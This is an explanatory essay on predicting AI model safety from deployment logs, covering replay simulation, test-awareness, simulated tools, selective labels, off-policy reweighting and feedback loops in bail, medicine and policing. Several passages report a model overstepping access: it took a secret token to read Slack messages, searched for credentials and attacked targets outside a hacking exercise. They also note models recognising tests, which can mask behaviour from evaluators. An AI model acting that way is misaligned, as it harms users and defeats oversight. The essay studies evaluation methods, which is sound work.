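A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The requests in that replay are the right ones, so a large gap between its fault rate and the real rate points to the environment. In symbols, if *A* is the rate on openings from GPT-5.2, *B* the rate on openings from GPT-5.4, and *R* the real rate, then

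*A*/*R* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*R*).

The first factor reflects changed requests, and the second reflects the environment. The two factors can cancel out. If changed requests doubled the forecast and a faulty environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. This is good news because developers can repair their own software, even though they can't control what users ask.

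The finding may not apply to a bigger change, however. These models came out within about seven months of each other, and people used them in similar ways. A model with new tools could attract requests that don't appear in the old log. At the agency, advice groups might notice that the new model accepts yearly accounts and tell every self-employed claimant to send them. Fault rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, so the researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation.

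The agency can use the same check, since it is already replaying the deployed model on its claims to measure chance differences. If the deployed model refused 200 of the 1,000 claims in January but refuses only 150 in the replay, something is wrong with the replay, perhaps a missing set of bank statements. The agency should fix that before drawing any conclusion about the candidate.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

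A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so developers want replayed conversations to look real. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file name seemed to reveal the conventional tests.

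The possibility of an alignment test came up in GPT-5.2's reasoning traces slightly less often in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the difference arises because tool errors and other surprises prompt such thoughts. If so, a simulation in which every tool works perfectly would be unrealistic in a way that matters, because a failed query led to the driver's refusal.

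### Simulated tools

Replay gets harder when a model uses tools. If the candidate requests the driver's earnings from the tax office a second time, the log contains no reply, because the deployed model made only one request. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files and services that earlier calls changed. Developers can rarely reconstruct all of those files and services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

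OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. It can give this tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, including its tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run commands
- a database of replies that tools gave in other sessions
- access to online services that lets it read but not change anything.

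The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model the real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the fault rates in the replays were also close to the real ones.

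That is an impressive improvement, but the judge and the tool simulator both used GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the judge's and simulator's instructions against each other over eight rounds. A different judge might detect signs that this one missed.

A simulated reply can also be realistic but false. A tool simulator could invent earnings of €900 or €4,000 for the driver's earlier months, and either would look plausible to a judge. The candidate might be right to pay him in the first case and to refuse him in the second. The replay can therefore test whether the candidate repeats the query, but not what would have happened to the driver afterwards. The agency could stop the replay after the query, or try several invented replies and check that the candidate handles each sensibly.

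Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again used simulated tools, this time to replay 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. In one of Astra's flagged replies, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

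The average improved, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

The simulation was also less convincing this time, fooling the judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, in 42.6 percent of comparisons. Astra's reasoning traces showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. This helps only if Astra's traces reveal when it suspects a test, and OpenAI found them less revealing than Sol's. The result is decent evidence that Astra behaves better on ordinary coding tasks, but weak evidence of what it would do if it were trying to avoid detection.

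### Faults that a replay won't find

OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, so a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages would turn up only about once. It says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure faults rarer than that. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the openings that are likely to cause trouble and weighting the results to correct for it, as the agency does when it chooses claims to review. This wouldn't help with a fault that depends on a new ability and that no old opening would provoke.

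The agency could replay a full month's 100,000 claims, since running the candidate costs far less than paying reviewers. But if the two models' answers differed on 4 percent of them, as in the smaller replay, reviewers would have 4,000 claims to read. The replay also would not reveal any serious error that both models made.

So developers also need tests for particular dangers, including tests based on past incidents. The UK's AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the rate in real use could be lower. A sample of ordinary coding tasks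 would contain hardly any situations like this, so the replay of 54,218 tasks could not have measured how Astra behaves in them.

### Outside auditing with public chats

Outsiders don't have access to a developer's private logs. To find out whether they could still do something similar, OpenAI's researchers replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

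Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. They also identified which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, though an auditor couldn't rely on it to choose between two similar models.

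Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning trace either. When Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the grading without it in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a confident answer hides doubts without seeing the trace.

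Public chats are a poor guide to agents that use tools. For the six faults most closely connected with tool use, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 times, which covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour including these six, so they probably averaged the errors differently. The weakness is understandable, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

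Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that both methods mostly measure everyday faults such as inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism.

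No independent group appears to have replicated Deployment Simulation so far. An outside group could repeat the WildChat replay with any model it can use, but it would need the developer's real fault rates to check its forecasts. Similarly, an auditor of the benefits agency could run the candidate on old claims from people who agreed to share them, but only the agency could say how often the released model went wrong.

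## What the log cannot show about decisions not taken

A replay shows where the candidate model would act differently from the deployed one, but the agency can't look up what would have happened as a result. This is the first problem with the premise that the recorded past is informative about the next model's decisions, since retraining is meant to make some decisions differently.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

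Suppose the agency pays 800 of 1,000 claims and refuses the other 200. Over the next year, the agency learns from tax returns and inspections that 40 of the payments were wrong. It learns much less about the refusals, because only a few claimants appeal. Most give up, and the agency never finds out whether they were entitled to the money.

Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because the decision determined whether anyone could see them. A bank has the same problem with the loans it turns down. *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that mistakes cannot be observed after a harsh decision, and that this may push people towards harshness. Officials at the agency usually hear nothing about claims they wrongly refuse, although an auditor may tell them about those they wrongly pay.

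It is easiest for a developer to train on the claims that have outcomes, which are mostly the paid ones. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, describes this as the most common approach and warns that the missing outcomes can lead to worse decisions. If the old model paid self-employed people only when they sent a full year of accounts, the outcomes would make self-employed claimants look very reliable, but they would be a poor guide to self-employed drivers who send one bank statement.

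Weighting works only if every kind of claim had some chance of selection, as with a stratified sample. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this is rarely a reasonable assumption here, because the cases people find easiest to reject never receive an outcome. One proposed solution fills the gaps with the experts' own judgement. If several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the method assumes they were right, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. This is sensible when the experts are good and reach their views independently. It would have failed in Michigan, where a rule about averaging wages could lead any number of officials to agree on the same false accusation.

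### What differences between judges can reveal

In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The court later learns whether a released defendant came to court and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a method called contraction for comparing a model with human decision-makers in such cases. It requires that cases reach the decision-makers more or less at random and that some of them are more lenient than others. Suppose that, before the agency had a model, it gave each of two officials 100 randomly chosen claims:

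1. The lenient official pays 90 claims, and 12 of the payments turn out to be wrong.
2. The strict official pays 80 claims, and 9 of the payments turn out to be wrong.
3. The developers have a model rank the lenient official's 90 paid claims by risk. They remove the ten riskiest, which leaves 80.
4. They count the wrong payments among those 80. If there are 6, the model has done better than the strict official at the same level of strictness.

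The agency knows every outcome it needs for this comparison, because the model only chooses which of the lenient official's paid claims to refuse. Random assignment makes the two officials' claims similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. But the method can't test a model that would pay 95 claims, since the outcomes of the extra five are missing. It is also unreliable if the most lenient official handled only a few claims. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

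In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a large study of bail, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City records to predict what defendants would do if released. They also used differences between judges, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear in court and 62.7 percent were arrested again.

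Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. If they had chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2 percent as many people, or a 75.8 percent larger reduction at the same rate of detention.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model replaces the judges' choices. Crime falls by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing falls by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges had jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how those people would have behaved. The reductions hold for every category of crime, including violent crime, which matters because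 a judge may care about more than the one outcome a model predicts.

Other researchers have since extended the approach to immigration detention. Many related studies use judges' strictness to estimate how detention affects defendants. They also assume, roughly, that any given person is more likely to be detained under a stricter judge. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that this assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently. For example, if one official distrusts bank statements and another distrusts employers' letters, the stricter of the two may still pay some people whom the other would refuse. The methods are still developing, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on current heuristics.

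The agency lost much of this variation when it replaced its officials, who differed in strictness, with one model that applies the same policy to everyone. The old officials' files would still be useful, as would differences between regional offices if each set its own threshold. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on the randomness in the model's choices.

### Reweighting the log

If the deployed model sometimes pays a kind of claim and sometimes sends it to an inspector, the agency can estimate how a different mixture of the two would have done. It gives more weight to the logged decisions that the new policy would make more often, and less to the others. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, uses the formula

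*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ)/π₀(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ).

- *V* is the estimated average result of the new policy, and *n* is the number of logged decisions.
- Σ means adding up over all of them.
- *r*ᵢ is the result of decision *i*, here 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
- π(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action *a*ᵢ in situation *x*ᵢ.
- π₀(*a*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ) is the deployed model's probability of taking it, which is the propensity in the decision record.

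Suppose an agency's deployed model handled 1,000 similar claims. It paid 900 of them, 810 correctly, and sent the other 100, chosen at random, to an inspector, who decided 98 correctly. The agency wants to know how a policy of inspecting half of such claims would have performed.

| Action | Claims | Right | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Right × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
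| Pay | 900 | 810 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 450 |
| Inspect | 100 | 98 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 908 | | | | 940 |

The new policy would have been right in about 94 percent of cases, compared with 90.8 percent for the old one. Each inspected claim now carries a weight of 5, so one more mistake by an inspector would lower the estimate by half a percentage point, while one more wrong payment would lower it by about 0.06 points.

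If the old model had inspected only ten claims, each would have a weight of 50, and a single mistake would move the estimate by five points. If it had never inspected any, the old probability would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate, however many payments were in the log.

The choice must be random, because we could learn little about ordinary claims from the inspectors' record on the 100 most suspicious ones. The formula works even if propensities differ from claim to claim, as long as every action the new policy might take on a claim has a propensity above zero.

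The more a candidate differs from the deployed model, the less the agency can learn about it from the log. If the candidate's propensity to refuse the driver is 0.05 instead of 0.81, his logged refusal gets a weight of about 0.06, and the agency has to rely on the few similar claims that the deployed model did not refuse.

This gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. The agency's model has three, but a chatbot can write countless replies, and the log will contain hardly any of them. The second part of the thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) addresses how to learn reliably from a fixed log under these conditions. Choosing evenly among all the actions when collecting the log also works poorly. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the new policy chooses among the ten best actions. With 1,000 logged decisions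 spread evenly over all the actions, many estimates of its success rate came out near zero or one. Concentrating on more informative actions greatly reduced the error, but this requires some idea of which actions are good before the data arrive.

Developers can also use the direct method, which trains a second model to predict the result of each action and averages its predictions. It works even when an action is rare, but the predictions may be wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. Suppose the second model predicts that both payments and inspections are right 90 percent of the time, so the direct estimate for the new policy is 90 percent. In the log, inspections were right 98 times, but the model predicted 90. Those eight extra successes, each with a weight of 5, add 40 successes per 1,000 claims and raise the estimate to 94 percent. The combined estimate is right on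 average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct, though large weights can still make it noisy.

### Facts the decision-maker saw

These corrections use only what is in the record, but a human decision-maker may have seen more. Suppose 200 claims look identical on file. A counter clerk paid 100 of them because the claimants brought original payslips, which nobody scanned, and refused the rest. Of the paid claims, 95 were valid. If only 60 of the refused claims were valid, a model trained on the outcomes of the paid claims would predict that 95 percent of such claims are valid, when only 77.5 percent are.

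This problem is called hidden confounding, because an unrecorded fact affected both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring it leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. More data of the same kind don't help, because a model trained on a million such claims would give the wrong answer with even higher confidence.

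When the log can't support a single figure, a reviewer can often give a range instead. In the earlier example, the agency paid 800 of 1,000 claims, 760 of them correctly. If it had paid all 1,000, the share of correct payments would have been between 76 percent, if none of the 200 refused claims was valid, and 96 percent, if all of them were. The range narrows to between 91 and 95 percent if the agency assumes that refused claims are at least as likely to be invalid as paid ones, but at most five times as likely.

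*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach to algorithms that might replace human decision-makers. When the humans may have seen information that isn't in the log, the paper derives ranges for some measures of error. A single figure requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, only chance determines which outcomes are known, and that every kind of case had a real chance of having its outcome observed.

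If the model alone made the decision and the record contains its full input, it can't have acted on anything missing from the record. Its log is therefore a better basis for reweighting than a judge's files, which may omit things the judge acted on. The log loses this advantage wherever a person intervenes, for example when inspectors pick which referrals to take first or a clerk overrides a refusal after a telephone call.

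### Logs of language models

Users of language models often choose which model to use, and their reasons don't appear in the log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes short summaries, picks a model known for them and then rates it highly. Such ratings would make the model look better than it would be if everyone used it. With coding assistants, the difficulty of the work may affect both which assistant a programmer uses and whether its code succeeds.

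Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with a replay of each model in the logged situations and a small experiment in which users get a model at random and rate its output. The experiment measures how good a given output is without the influence of the user's choice. To estimate how a model would do in a situation, the developer replays the model there and averages the experimental ratings for outputs like the ones it writes. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the replay and the experiment are enough to compare models, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

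The proof assumes that the model's output depends only on the recorded input and chance, and that the experiment included outputs similar to those in the replay. The proof covers only a single reply. In a long conversation, the user's unrecorded wishes shape later messages, which influence what the model writes, so the result no longer applies.

In a test with news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis used real outputs from 20 models but simulated the users' choices. They measured regret, the average gap between the score of the recommended model and that of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

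| Logged ratings | Randomised ratings | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised ratings and made no real difference when there were 200. Small gaps in this table may be due to chance, since the experiment-only method's regret differs between 2,000 and 20,000 logged ratings even though it doesn't use them. The biased log was also less harmful than the theory might suggest. A method that used only the log had the second-best average rank of the six compared, behind one that pooled both sources.

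Doubly robust correction had mixed results in the same test. When developers had relied on the log alone, it reduced the typical error in a model's estimated value from 0.048 to 0.039, but it nearly doubled the error for the experiment-only method, from 0.084 to 0.161. A few hundred randomised ratings spread over 20 models leave only a handful for each, so the correction mostly added noise.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) tried reweighting on a working system. To keep the number of actions manageable, it treated each of the coach's replies as a choice of tool and style rather than of exact wording. It capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29 percent of them reached the cap, so the estimates didn't depend on a few very large weights.

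Two other checks were less reassuring. Many users never rated the replies, and a model could partly predict which users would. Given one rated and one unrated reply, it picked the rated one about 71 percent of the time. The study also had to estimate how likely the old system was to make each choice, and its estimates for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

An error of that size can make a reweighted estimate badly wrong. If the benefits agency hadn't saved its propensities and had guessed that the model inspected 25 percent of claims instead of 10, the weights would be 2 for inspections and 0.67 for payments. The estimate for the new policy would fall from 94 to about 74 percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of claims would bring it back up to 92 percent. The coaching study used this technique, among others.

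### Long tasks and untried actions

The coaching study evaluates one turn at a time and doesn't claim to measure the value of a policy over a long conversation. In a task with many steps, a session's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If a candidate is twice as likely as the old model to take each of ten logged steps, the session's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the candidate would never take one of the logged steps, the session's weight is zero.

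*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the logged sessions and runs the new agent in it, so it needs no weights and works even when the old agent's propensities are unknown. But the simulator's predictions, like the invented tool replies in OpenAI's replays, can be plausible and false, particularly after an action the old agent rarely took.

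Learning a new policy from the log is harder than evaluating a given one. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed log without trying any actions itself. It estimates each action's value, which is the total reward expected after taking it, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the agency's old model telephoned the employer in only two claims, and both went well. The program would estimate that telephoning succeeds 100 percent of the time and pick it over inspection, which succeeded in 98 of 100 cases. Estimates based on few trials are the most erratic, so the action with the highest estimate is often one that went well by chance.

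A program that could act would try telephoning, fail a few times and lower its estimate. A program learning only from the log cannot test the estimate this way, so the error remains. In a long task the error also spreads, because the value of an early step includes the estimated value of the best later step. If the later step is overestimated, every route to it looks good.

Pessimistic methods counter this by lowering the estimates for actions with little evidence. A simple version subtracts 1/√*n* from an action's estimated success rate, where *n* is the number of trials. Payment, with 900 trials, falls from 0.90 to 0.87. Inspection falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and telephoning falls from 1.00 to 0.29, so the program chooses inspection. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, similarly lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the log. The drawback is that the new policy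 stays close to what the old system already did, so a pessimistic program won't identify telephoning as the best choice even if it is.

Some limits also apply to every method unless further assumptions are made. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) starts from two favourable assumptions: that a weighted sum of a fixed number of features gives the exact value of every action in every situation, and that the log covers these features well, with plenty of variation in each. Under these assumptions, a moderate amount of data is enough for one-step decisions. For tasks with many steps, the paper proves that some problems require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the goal is only to estimate the value of one given policy.

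*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives the minimum as proportional to (*d*/2)ᴴ, where *d* is the number of features and *H* is the number of steps. With ten features, this factor is 3,125 for five steps and almost 10 million for ten. Small errors in the estimates grow at each step, even with good coverage of the features.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar result under the stronger assumption that the log adequately covers the situations other policies would reach. Even in three-step tasks, some problems still require an amount of data that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations. That number is practically unlimited for an agent whose situations consist of free text.

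Both results concern worst cases constructed to be difficult, and real tasks may be much easier. The results don't apply to a benefits model that makes one decision per claim. But they give reason to doubt that a large enough log would, by itself, reveal the best way to carry out a long task.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

The easiest remedy is to save propensities, the probabilities the model assigned to each action. The agency's model already chooses partly by chance, so storing these three numbers per claim would let the agency use the log as a small, unplanned experiment. If the agency instead made the model always take its most probable action, the model would treat identical claims identically, but the agency could no longer estimate from the log how the other actions would have done.

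The agency can also audit refused claims. An inspector would visit the claimant and collect new facts, whereas a reviewer judges the existing record. Suppose inspectors audit 200 of the month's 20,000 refusals, chosen at random, and find that ten of those claimants were entitled to benefits. The true share of wrongful refusals is probably between about 3 and 9 percent, or 500 to 1,800 people a month. At four hours each, the audits would take 800 hours. The agency could then pay the ten people it had wrongly refused.

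An audit can establish whether the driver was entitled in January because the model's decision did not affect that. In a bail case, no inspector can find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The agency also has some questions that an audit cannot answer, such as whether an inspection discourages people with valid claims. It can answer those only by trying both actions on similar people, most reliably by assigning the actions at random.

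Randomisation costs money and disrupts the service, so Jin and Syrgkanis expect such experiments to stay small. Suppose the agency paid €1,000 on each of 200 randomly chosen claims it had refused, to see what happened. If 95 percent of the refusals had been right, €190,000 would go to people who weren't entitled to it. The audits would cost about €40,000 at €50 an hour and would show just as well who was entitled.

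The ethical objection is more serious. Two families in the same circumstances would get different treatment because of a random number, and neither would have agreed to it. A court could reasonably ask whether a random number is a relevant consideration.

Defenders of randomising can reply that chance already affects decisions. Which judge hears a bail case depends on chance, and the agency's model would have treated the driver differently about one time in five. Doctors also accept random assignment in trials when they don't know which treatment is better. These are good arguments for randomising where there is real doubt, but patients in a trial normally consent, and accidental unfairness doesn't justify adding more on purpose.

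The agency could limit the experiment to claims its reviewers disagree about, and to a choice between paying and inspecting. It should never refuse a claim at random, because that could cut off a family's income just to collect data. The driver's claim might have qualified if the reviewers had disagreed about it. These limits would make the experiment easier to defend, but its results would apply only to borderline claims, so the agency would still have to audit some of the claims its reviewers all want to refuse.

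## How past errors and feedback loops carry over

Audits and saved propensities can supply many of the outcomes missing from a log. But even a log with every outcome can mislead the next model, because whoever made the decisions may have repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

### Copied discrimination

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for every place, so a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to do the first round of selection. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how he studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90 to 95 percent with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The program also gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality later found the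 school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

The program introduced no new bias, because the selectors had been making the same choices by hand. If the school had asked them to review the program's decisions, they would have approved nearly all of them. High agreement with human reviewers shows that a model has learned to copy their judgments, which is desirable only if those judgments were right.

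A reviewer would have learned little from single records. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so the 60 were spread among some 1,500 rejections, or one in 25. A reviewer who opened one of those 60 files would probably have seen a decent candidate who, like many others, had just missed an interview. Totals would have shown the pattern for women, but the application form didn't ask about race, which the program had guessed from surnames and places of birth. St George's had more students with non-European-sounding names than most London medical schools, 12 percent compared with 5 percent at Westminster. Without the same figure for applicants, nobody could tell whether 12 percent was fair. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the form.

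The fault was easy to find in the program itself. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported it to the commission in December 1986. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, many of the staff involved in selection did not know what the program contained, and those who knew failed to report the bias. The benefits agency's model has no readable rule about surnames, so its reviewers would have to test it by changing names, as they could with the driver's postcode.

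### The wrong measure

A history can also be wrong because it measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients, partly because they have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The paper estimates that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

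SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, notes that the software predicted costs accurately. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other $6,000, and the software predicts both figures correctly. A reviewer who checked whether the predictions had come true would mark both as right. The reviewer could find the mistake in the second patient's file alone by using her list of illnesses to judge whether she needed help. Reviewers would still have to compare many files to discover that such mistakes happened mostly to Black patients.

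If the agency counts a refusal as wrong only when the appeals office overturns it, it will miss the errors that people don't appeal. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two towns. In the town with a free advice centre, 50 appeal and win. In the other, only ten do. The log then contains five times as many wrong refusals from the first town, and a model trained on it would learn to be careful mainly with people who have good advisers.

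### A log that the system wrote

The agency's own decisions can distort its log even if nobody is prejudiced and the measure is right. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data its next version learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop in police patrols as drawing coloured balls from an urn. The model fits fraud inspections just as well.

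Suppose the agency has one inspector for two districts, North and South, and the inspector finds a fraud on 10 percent of visits to either district. The log starts with 60 frauds in the North and 40 in the South, perhaps because of an old campaign.

1. The urn holds 60 red balls for the North and 40 black balls for the South.
2. Each morning, a program draws a ball at random, sends the inspector to the matching district and puts the ball back.
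3. If the inspector finds a fraud, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

The North gets about 60 percent of the visits, so it also supplies about 60 percent of the new frauds. If the first 100 new records split 60 to 40, the log stands at 120 to 80 and the North's share hasn't changed. The share stays at 60 percent on average, but it varies by chance before eventually settling. Ensign and colleagues show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Here the distribution is Beta(60, 40), which has an average of 60 percent and gives the North only about a 2 percent chance of ending with half the visits or fewer. The distribution depends only on the starting records. If the log had started with only ten frauds, six of them in the North, the average would be the same but the spread would be three times as wide, so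 luck in the first few visits would matter a great deal.

Every record in this log is true. The inspector went to the North, and the claimant there was a fraudster. Reviewers could approve every decision without noticing that the South has just as much fraud, because nobody made the visits that would have revealed it.

If the true rates differ even slightly, the program doesn't settle on a fair split. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10 percent in the North and 11 percent in the South, the South eventually gets all the visits. A visit to the South is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes further visits there more likely. An agency that only wanted to catch as much fraud as possible might accept this, since the South has more. But its records would suggest that the North had hardly any fraud, when the two rates are nearly equal.

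This result describes what happens after an unlimited number of visits, and the drift can be very slow. Starting from 60 to 40 in the North's favour, the South would draw level only after roughly 65,000 visits across both districts, or about 180 years at one a day. With rates this close, an agency is more likely to be stuck with its old bias than to see a runaway loop. Larger differences between the rates speed up the drift, and so does deleting old records, because each new record then makes up more of the log. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the program was sending all patrols to the district with the most crime, whose fair share was 57 or 61 percent, depending on the district it was paired with.

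Their correction is to discard new records in proportion to how often the program visits a district. After 1,000 visits to the two districts with equal fraud, it would work like this:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Frauds found | 60 | 40 |
| Share of new records kept for training | 40% | 60% |
| Records added to the training data | 24 | 24 |

Both districts now add the same number, so the original 60 and 40 gradually matter less. The agency could instead keep every record and divide it by the district's share of visits, much as it weights its review samples, so that 60/0.6 and 40/0.4 both come to 100. Both methods assume that an hour of inspection is equally thorough everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if recorded crime didn't track real crime.

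Tips from the public keep the program from ending all visits to the North, but they don't remove the error. Suppose the fraud rate is 20 percent in the South and 10 percent in the North, and tips arrive at those rates and count for half the weight in the data. The North should get a third of the visits, but the paper's formula gives it 27 percent.

### Police patrols and visa applications

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran Oakland's police records of drug crime through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. They also estimated drug use in each part of the city from a national health survey. Drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly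 twice the rate of White people.

They then simulated the loop by assuming that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these extra crimes to the next day's data, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the places it had already picked.

This is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces a bias in its data, but weaker evidence of how fast the bias would grow, because the researchers chose the 20 percent themselves. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent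 check. She added that the loop would make even perfectly representative data unrepresentative. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Ensign and colleagues later applied their correction to the same algorithm, and its predictions fluctuated around roughly the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

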